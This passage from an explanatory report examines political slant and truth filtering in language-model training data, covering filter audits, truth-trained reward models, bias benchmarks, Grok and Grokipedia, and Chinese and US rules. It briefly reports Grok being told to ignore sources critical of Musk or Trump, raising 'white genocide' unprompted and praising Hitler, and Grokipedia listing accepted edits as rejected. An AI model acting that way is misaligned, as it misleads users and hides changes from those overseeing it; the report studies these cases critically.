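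The researchers then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. A program found people's names in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The "post-colonial" group covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

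| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to popular web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that reducing harmful text also reduces the representation of vulnerable groups. The evidence is clearer for women than for people from former colonies, whose mentions were removed by the list of sexual words less often than those of Westerners of the same gender. Pornography accounts for some of the gap in removal between men and women. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the top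 five before filtering.

The effect on the training text as a whole is small. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, judging from the table, would make up 21.2% after filtering with the list of sexual words. Most of the imbalance was therefore already on the web. Selecting text that resembles popular web pages would raise women's share to 24.7%, because that filter removes mentions of men more often. But it is a poor way to remove harmful text, since it let through 69% of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

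The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. The most frequent matches for the list of slurs included "married to", which appears in many harmless biographies. The audit covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, and it counts who the text is about, not who wrote it.

### Sentences that people would keep

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this work to transgender people and world regions in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested four filters and three guardrails (programs that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers) on text from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, except for one filter that flagged almost nothing.

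| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

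The largest gap was for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned the region, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, but the list of slurs flagged 0.2%. Many of these sentences may therefore come from pornographic pages, in which case the systems flagged them because of the pages' content rather than the region.

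These percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that a filter would remove three quarters of everything written about transgender people. They can also differ between groups even when a filter removes the same share of the text about each. Suppose that a word list flags 10 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and that other filters flag 10 more sentences about the first group but only 3 more about the second. The word list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 77% of those about the second, although it would remove 1% of the text about each. The researchers also collected 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, but they did not include these in the comparison between groups.

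Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. These rates don't apply to flagged text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

In 76 cases the students wanted to keep practical information, such as a description of how to examine a wart, which the toxicity classifier had flagged. In 54 cases they wanted to preserve a political viewpoint. In one of these, all three guardrails had flagged a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. A student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view, but the sentence also makes a factual claim, which the study did not check. A filter against misinformation would have to handle many sentences that combine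 a political view with a factual claim.

### Whether training for truth shifts a model's politics

A slant can also appear after pretraining. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: TruthfulQA, school science questions, facts from Wikipedia, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models.

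The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. The gap usually grew with model size.

Fulay and colleagues considered whether politically slanted training data could explain the lean. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets had political content, and the lean appeared even though they removed that content before training. They also considered style, because if words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements, a model could learn to penalize the word rather than the falsehood. They tested this by training a simple program that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written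 facts, but not when trained on the other three sets.

Another possibility is that left-leaning statements are more often correct, so a model trained on true statements learns to prefer them. The results by topic offer limited support for this. Summing the coefficients in the researchers' analysis gives left-leaning statements an advantage of 0.23 points on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, and right-leaning statements an advantage of 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. If facts were the main cause, the gap should be larger for climate change than for unions or the death penalty, because evidence can settle more of the disagreement about climate change.

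The study does not establish why the models favour the left. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's statements more convincing. It is also unclear whether training for truth creates a stronger lean than training for something else. Researchers could test this by training the same models to prefer the false statements. If the models still favoured the left, the preference for truth would not be the cause.

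### Political slant in the training text

The lean may have come from pretraining. The closest recent follow-up, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), used language models to classify samples of documents from open training collections as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
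|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final, more heavily filtered part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.66 |
| Example answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

About 2% to 6% of the documents leaned left or right. The more heavily filtered part of Olmo 3's pretraining text was no more left-leaning than the rest, but it also drew on different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents could be higher.

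Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions expressed in the training text with those the models expressed on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88. It was lowest for Pythia, at 0.66, and not statistically significant because the model gave so many unusable answers. Fulay and colleagues also used Pythia, so its training text, the Pile, is a plausible but unproven source of the lean in their reward models. A correlation across eight issues also can't prove that the text caused the models' positions.

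These counts don't show whether either side's documents are accurate. A collection could contain more left-leaning text because more people publish it, because filters favour the people who write it, or both.

### Political questionnaires

Many studies measure a model's slant with a questionnaire designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which presents 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, and can't choose a neutral answer. The test places them on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian.

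*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used instructions that forced models to pick an option. When the researchers left out that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer. The models usually either presented both sides or said they had no opinions.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement roughly doubled its distance from the centre on both scales. The shift was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

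Röttger and colleagues also asked for a blog post or a speech instead of a choice between options. GPT-3.5 then switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Part of what looks like a political position may therefore be a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements.

The general direction of a model's political leaning is more stable than its exact position. Both models stayed on the libertarian left in every multiple-choice wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing an earlier finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German guide that matches voters with parties and found that models leaned towards left-wing parties.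 The larger models leaned most strongly. But a questionnaire can't show whether a model is less accurate about one side's claims.

### Paired prompts

Developers have moved towards tests that resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the earlier models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

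OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show political bias. That figure depends heavily on how rarely people ask about politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for and against a policy. A grader checks whether both answers have similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude ran with its usual background instructions, which ask for balance, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, so small differences mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, though its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of a sample.

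In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, repeated Anthropic's test on newer models and added a stricter one. They gave each model the same request about subjects that play similar roles for the left and the right, such as gun control and gun rights. A grader then looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and loaded words, and checked whether the model treated both subjects alike. A separate score measured how helpful the answers were.

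| Model | Anthropic's test | Similar framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training for consistency | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam". A model can therefore help both sides and still frame them differently. The low framing scores partly reflect a strict grading scale, so they don't show the share of answers that are biased. The last row shows that training can reduce the problem, but the training and the framing test used the same list of techniques.

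The models used to judge answers may be biased too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judge models on sample texts and found that they agreed closely but did not place a balanced answer at the centre. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are neutral. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, checked its judge more thoroughly by adding a second judge, hiding the countries' names and having two people rate 50 pairs of answers. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly.

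Most of these tests focus on American politics in English. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's scoring to other languages and reports that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Users' judgments are another possible measure. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which a small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

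None of these scores measures whether a chatbot's claims are true. A chatbot that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would get a perfect score on a test of balance. Training a model for balance alone could therefore undo some of the benefit of removing misinformation from its training data.

### Three causes of an unequal result

A truth filter might remove more conservative documents than liberal ones, or the reverse, for several reasons. The filter may make more mistakes about one side. One side may have published more false text on the subjects in question. Or the people who labelled the filter's training examples may have treated one side's values as factual errors.

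An audit that reports only removal rates can't distinguish between the first two. If f is the share of a side's documents that are false, c the share of false documents that the filter catches, and w the share of true documents that it wrongly removes, then

removed = f · c + (1 − f) · w.

In this invented example, the filter catches 90% of false documents on both sides.

| | False documents | True documents wrongly removed | All documents removed |
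|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Side B, if it publishes more falsehoods | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| Side B, if the filter makes more mistakes | 10% | 14.4% | 22% |

The filter removes 22% of side B's documents in both cases. In the first case, it treats both sides' true documents alike, while in the second it removes nearly three times as many true documents from side B as from side A. Equalizing the two sides' overall removal rates would not fix either problem. To do so in the first case, the developer would have to keep more of side B's falsehoods or remove more of side A's true documents.

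The same ambiguity affects chatbots that check facts. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites a finding that AI assistants on social media rate posts by Republicans as less accurate. The assistants could be biased against Republicans, or the posts could contain more errors.

AlDahoul and Zaki separate the effect of the speaker from that of the claim by showing a model the same fact-checked claim several times and changing only who posted it. In one example, the poster of a false claim about slot machines is a line cook, a warehouse worker, an accountant or a company executive. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from the poster's job. Among the model families that passed their checks, only those trained with one open post-training recipe became more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point. None of the seven commercial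 models they tested in October 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, was more suspicious of such posters.

An auditor could run the same experiment with political parties instead of jobs. This would detect a bias against the speaker, but not a tendency to misjudge the kinds of claims that one side makes more often. To detect that tendency, the auditor needs a random sample of documents from each side, including those the filter kept. Fact-checkers who can't see the source would label each claim as true, false or impossible to settle with evidence. The auditor could then calculate f, c and w for each side.

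An audit needs to count value judgments separately from factual errors, because a statement such as "The death penalty is wrong" doesn't belong in an error rate. A filter that removes such statements more often from one political side is biased, whatever the facts are. Sentences like the one about asylum and voters have to be split into a claim that evidence can settle and an opinion. If fact-checkers with different politics label the same sentences, their disagreements can show where the line between claim and opinion is unclear.

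The same distinction would help explain the political lean in truth-trained reward models. Researchers could sort the pairs of political statements into factual and moral ones, and have fact-checkers label the factual ones. If the models favoured left-leaning statements only where these were factually correct, the facts would explain the lean. If they also favoured left-leaning statements that were false or that concerned moral questions, the lean would need another explanation.

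Existing fact-checks can't supply all of this data. PolitiFact's archive, from which AlDahoul and Zaki took their claims, is useful for testing how a model reacts to different speakers. But journalists choose which claims to check, so the share of false claims in the archive doesn't show how much false text either side has put on the web.

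## How developers and governments decide what counts as true

Fact-checkers can label a few thousand sentences for an audit, but a developer filtering training data needs verdicts on billions of pages and has to choose whose to use. Several people and programs usually influence which pages are kept, often without anyone treating it as a decision about truth.

| Who decides | How the decision reaches the model | Example |
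|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They choose the "good" text that a quality filter learns to recognise | GPT-3's filter |
| A language model | It grades sample pages, and a smaller filter copies the grades | FineWeb-Edu |
| Fact-checkers | They publish verdicts, and a developer trains the model on them | Raza and colleagues' correction pairs |
| A company's owner or managers | They order new instructions or new training text | Grok |
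| Officials | They set rules for training text or conditions for purchases | China and the United States |

Only fact-checkers start with individual claims and give their evidence for each. The other decisions are more general, which makes it harder to find out which claims they affect.

### Elon Musk's plan for Grok

The most public attempt by an owner to change what a chatbot treats as true involves Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpacexAI). The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". In June 2025 he announced that a new version of the model would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result.

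Musk also asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts", meaning claims that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, users' suggestions included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories.

Musk was right that web text contains many errors, and ordinary quality filters don't check for them. But Grok learned from the same text it was supposed to correct, so it might keep any myth it had learned. One model's mistakes would also be more uniform than those of millions of authors, and Krestnikov's small models stopped favoring true answers when errors followed a single rule. If some of the "divisive facts" were false and Grok had firmly learned the opposite, training on them might make its other answers worse, as in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments.

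Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be fairly expensive but that xAI might try. She saw the problem as wider than Musk because a few companies control the models and have their own incentives, and she suggested treating powerful models like utilities. Axios also gives an example from the other end of the political spectrum, in which Google and Meta apparently tried to correct for a lack of diversity in their image data. Their models produced pictures of Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis.

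xAI already had a quicker way to change Grok's answers. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places in front of every conversation. Changing it requires no training, and the company can reverse the change within minutes. The table separates such changes from changes to training data.

| Date | Event | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | System prompt | xAI called the change unauthorized and reversed it |
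| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Probably the system prompt | xAI blamed an "unauthorized change" |
| June 2025 | Musk announced the rewriting and retraining | Training data | No public evidence that xAI carried out the full plan |
| July 2025 | xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and Grok soon praised Hitler in posts | System prompt | xAI removed the instruction |
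| October 2025 | xAI launched Grokipedia | A public encyclopedia | Online, but apparently frozen since April 2026 |

xAI has published Grok's system prompt, which lets outsiders spot some changes. The Decoder cautions that the company can also alter answers through updates on its servers. Outsiders have even less chance of detecting a change in the training data, because they can't read it off the finished model.

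### Grokipedia and the later training data

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, is the closest thing xAI has released to the rewritten corpus. According to Fortune (2025), Musk said that Grok looks at a source such as a Wikipedia page and determines what is true, partly true, false or missing. Many Grokipedia articles began as copies of Wikipedia's. PolitiFact quotes a Wikimedia Foundation executive's reply that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist". *What did Elon change?*, a study of 883,858 Grokipedia articles (2025), cites an earlier review that found articles on the most-edited topics highly derivative of Wikipedia, with less emphasis on attribution.

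Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok accepts or rejects them. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages. Before late April 2026, Grok accepted 76.5% of the factual corrections, and an earlier study had found that a typical decision took about three minutes. The decisions stopped after April 24, leaving 13,002 suggestions unanswered by early August. One of these concerned the well-documented fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June.

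The public record of decisions is unreliable too. After a mass rewrite in March, the site began to list some accepted edits as rejected. For one actress's entry, nine of ten approved edits changed to "rejected", although the article seemed to contain them. Wikipedia's editors also make mistakes and have biases, but readers can look up who changed a sentence and read or reopen the dispute about it.

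Grokipedia also affects other companies' chatbots. According to a count reported by DiResta and Robertson, AI answers cited it about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia was cited about 25 million times.

It is unclear whether Grok now learns from Grokipedia. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including posts on X and synthetic text from the company's own models. The stated uses of synthetic text include adding examples in languages and subjects where training data is scarce, a much smaller task than rewriting human knowledge. The summary mentions neither Grokipedia nor a rewritten corpus. But the company's crawler collected public web pages until June 2026, so it could have picked up Grokipedia articles.

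The summary gives the selection criteria only as "quality and safety". That description would fit both a filter that removes medical myths and one that removes criticism of the company's owner.

### China's rules for training text

China regulates training data directly. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires providers to take "effective measures" to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data". The draft would have required providers to ensure that the data was true, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but the final text requires them only to make an effort.

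The measures don't define truth. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and lists fake and harmful information alongside incitement to subversion and content that harms the nation's image.

A national standard, in effect since November 2025, adds numbers. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a provider has to:

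1. Sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. Sample the collected text again, with the same 5% limit.
3. Filter everything that remains, using keywords, classifiers or human checks.

In the suggested test of the result, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96% must pass. Automatic checks cover at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass.

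"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 categories, including false and harmful information, discrimination and damage to the national image, but not ordinary inaccuracy. An accurate report could count towards the 5% if it harmed the national image, but a wrong date in a history article normally wouldn't. The limit applies to whole sources, so developers couldn't use any articles from a news site with 6% prohibited content.

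The standard describes a model's answers as accurate when they agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This works for the coughing myth, which doctors reject, but less well for a disputed political event, because mainstream perception depends partly on what the state has allowed people to publish.

The 2023 measures let officials make providers explain their data sources and labelling rules, but give the public no similar right. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, still lists the 2023 measures as part of the current framework. It also reports the regulator's statement that the providers of Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots have tightened their review of training content, but gives no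 figures showing whether the content became more accurate.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The American rules cover only what the federal government buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
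- *Ideological neutrality* means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order defines truth by a method rather than a list of correct answers, and few researchers would object to that method. The neutrality principle is harder to apply evenly, because the only dogma it names, DEI, belongs to one side of American politics. The order's description of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which is a matter of accuracy, but it also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and dispute. A developer who excluded these concepts as ideology would be taking a side. Brookings, a think tank, asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice.

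The president's budget director issued the guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must request basic documents, including a usage policy and a summary of the model or its data. They may also ask what a developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, how the model scored on bias tests, and whether the developer changed it to satisfy a foreign government. The last question would cover a model adjusted to meet the Chinese standard. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it. In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce both principles.

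The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since changed its own contract terms twice. The first version was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the second, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final one.

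| Version | What the contractor must do | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Names DEI as an example of dogma |
| June 2026 draft | Ensure that it does | Drops DEI and names the selection of training data as one way to introduce bias |
| In effect since October 19, 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to produce accurate, objective answers to factual questions | Drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments |

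Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies had objected to the principles. The software industry group BSA said the principles were infeasible to implement. The final clause is policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

The government has kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and to suspend their use at any time. What counts as neutral in practice may therefore depend on those tests. Under the June draft, GSA could keep its benchmarks secret until it used the results against a contractor.

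### The argument over removal

Supporters of removal point out that unfiltered text has its own slant. Its mix of views depends on who publishes the most, who copies it and who blocks the programs that collect web pages, as the counts of state media in open collections show, so a developer who leaves the mix alone is still choosing it. Supporters add that some claims are settled, so a chatbot has no reason to treat the coughing myth as one opinion among several.

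Opponents reply that a classifier reproduces the views of the people who labelled its examples. Experts also change their minds, and a filter can make an old consensus harder to correct. Users can check a false answer, but they can't see what is missing from the training data. A chatbot whose training data omits one side of a dispute may not mention that the dispute exists.

Supporters and critics of curation are partly arguing about different things. The web is already slanted, so leaving the data uncorrected isn't neutral, but a company's corrections might not be any less slanted. Classifiers make mistakes, so what they remove needs checking, but existing quality filters have the same faults and already discard most of the web. The case for curation depends largely on how often the decision-maker is wrong, whether the mistakes favour one side, and whether anyone can discover and reverse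 them.

### A myth, a reversal and a question of values

The coughing myth is the easiest case for removal. The evidence is clear, believing the myth can be fatal, and no political group has a stake in it. In the earlier example, a filter that kept 95% of the true pages and 5% of the false ones greatly raised the share of true text. The main risk is that the filter will also remove pages that debunk the myth.

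Experts sometimes reverse their advice, as they did on peanuts. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until the age of three. A randomised trial published in 2015 found that feeding peanuts to high-risk babies greatly reduced peanut allergy, and American guidelines began to recommend this practice in 2017.

Suppose that a developer had applied the same filter while the old advice was in force, to 1,000 pages of which 800 recommended waiting and 200 recommended early feeding. The filter would have kept 760 pages with the old advice and 10 with what turned out to be the better advice. By Mohri and colleagues' formula, the gain is

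−log(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95/0.05) ≈ −2.7,

so the filter would have made the model much worse at giving the answer that doctors now accept. Its error rates are the same as in the coughing example, but the official verdict was wrong.

A verdict therefore needs a date and a way to reopen it, though developers needn't keep every fringe claim in case it turns out to be right, since most never do. Removing the old advice from the training data today would also leave a model unable to explain to a grandparent why the recommendation changed.

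No experiment can show whether the death penalty is wrong, so a truth filter has no correct answer to work with. Some related questions are factual, such as how many people a state has executed. Whether the death penalty deters murder is also a factual question, but in 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not answer it. A truthful chatbot should say that the question is unresolved, as the American order's provision on uncertainty would require.

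Removing one side's moral arguments would therefore be plain developer bias. A developer could instead reweight the two sides to correct for the slant of the web, but choosing the target balance is also a value judgment. The target could be equal shares, the balance of public opinion or the balance among people who study the subject.

### Remedies for developer bias

Publishing criteria is the easiest remedy, but only if they are specific. An outsider can't check decisions against a phrase like "quality and safety". A useful entry for the coughing myth would state the claim, the medical evidence against it, who made the decision and when, how many pages the filter removed, and when someone will review the decision. Even detailed rules aren't enough on their own. The Chinese standard has public thresholds, but its categories still mix falsehood with political offence.

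Outside reviewers can check whether a developer follows its criteria without reading the whole collection. If 20% of a random sample of 400 removed pages were accurate, the true share would probably be between 16% and 24%, however many pages the filter had removed. Reviewers do need access to the removed text. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* compares the company's public statements with a list of disclosure standards, which can reveal missing information but can't show whether a filter is fair. Government inspectors have more power, but the Chinese measures and the American order show that governments bring their own politics. A panel chosen by people with different views would be harder for a company or a government to steer.

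Labelling a page is less risky than removing it because the text stays in place, and a later developer can change a label more easily than recover a lost page. But labelling a page "false" requires the same judgment as removing it, and such warnings mostly failed when researchers used them in training. A web address or a date is a safer label because it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of the claim. Dates would suit the peanut advice particularly well, but the experiments on source labels used web addresses, so they don't show whether a model would learn to prefer newer advice.

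Treating facts and values separately would prevent the worst mistakes. A developer could filter or correct settled factual claims, present unresolved ones as uncertain, and test answers to moral questions for balance instead of accuracy. GSA's final clause is a partial step in this direction because it focuses on factual questions. Concepts that combine facts and values are harder to handle. For instance, researchers can measure income differences between racial groups, but whether these amount to systemic racism depends on a definition and partly on values. Separating facts from values narrows the dispute, but people with different politics would still have to agree on where to draw the line.

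Open training datasets offer the strongest check. Olmo 3's web text starts from Common Crawl, which is also public, so outsiders can compare the two to see what the filters removed. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose code and training, validation and testing data are all public. Most commercial developers couldn't meet that definition without changing what they train on. SpacexAI, for example, uses licensed material and conversations with users, which it can't simply publish. Such a company could still release the addresses of the public web pages it removed as false, with its reasons.
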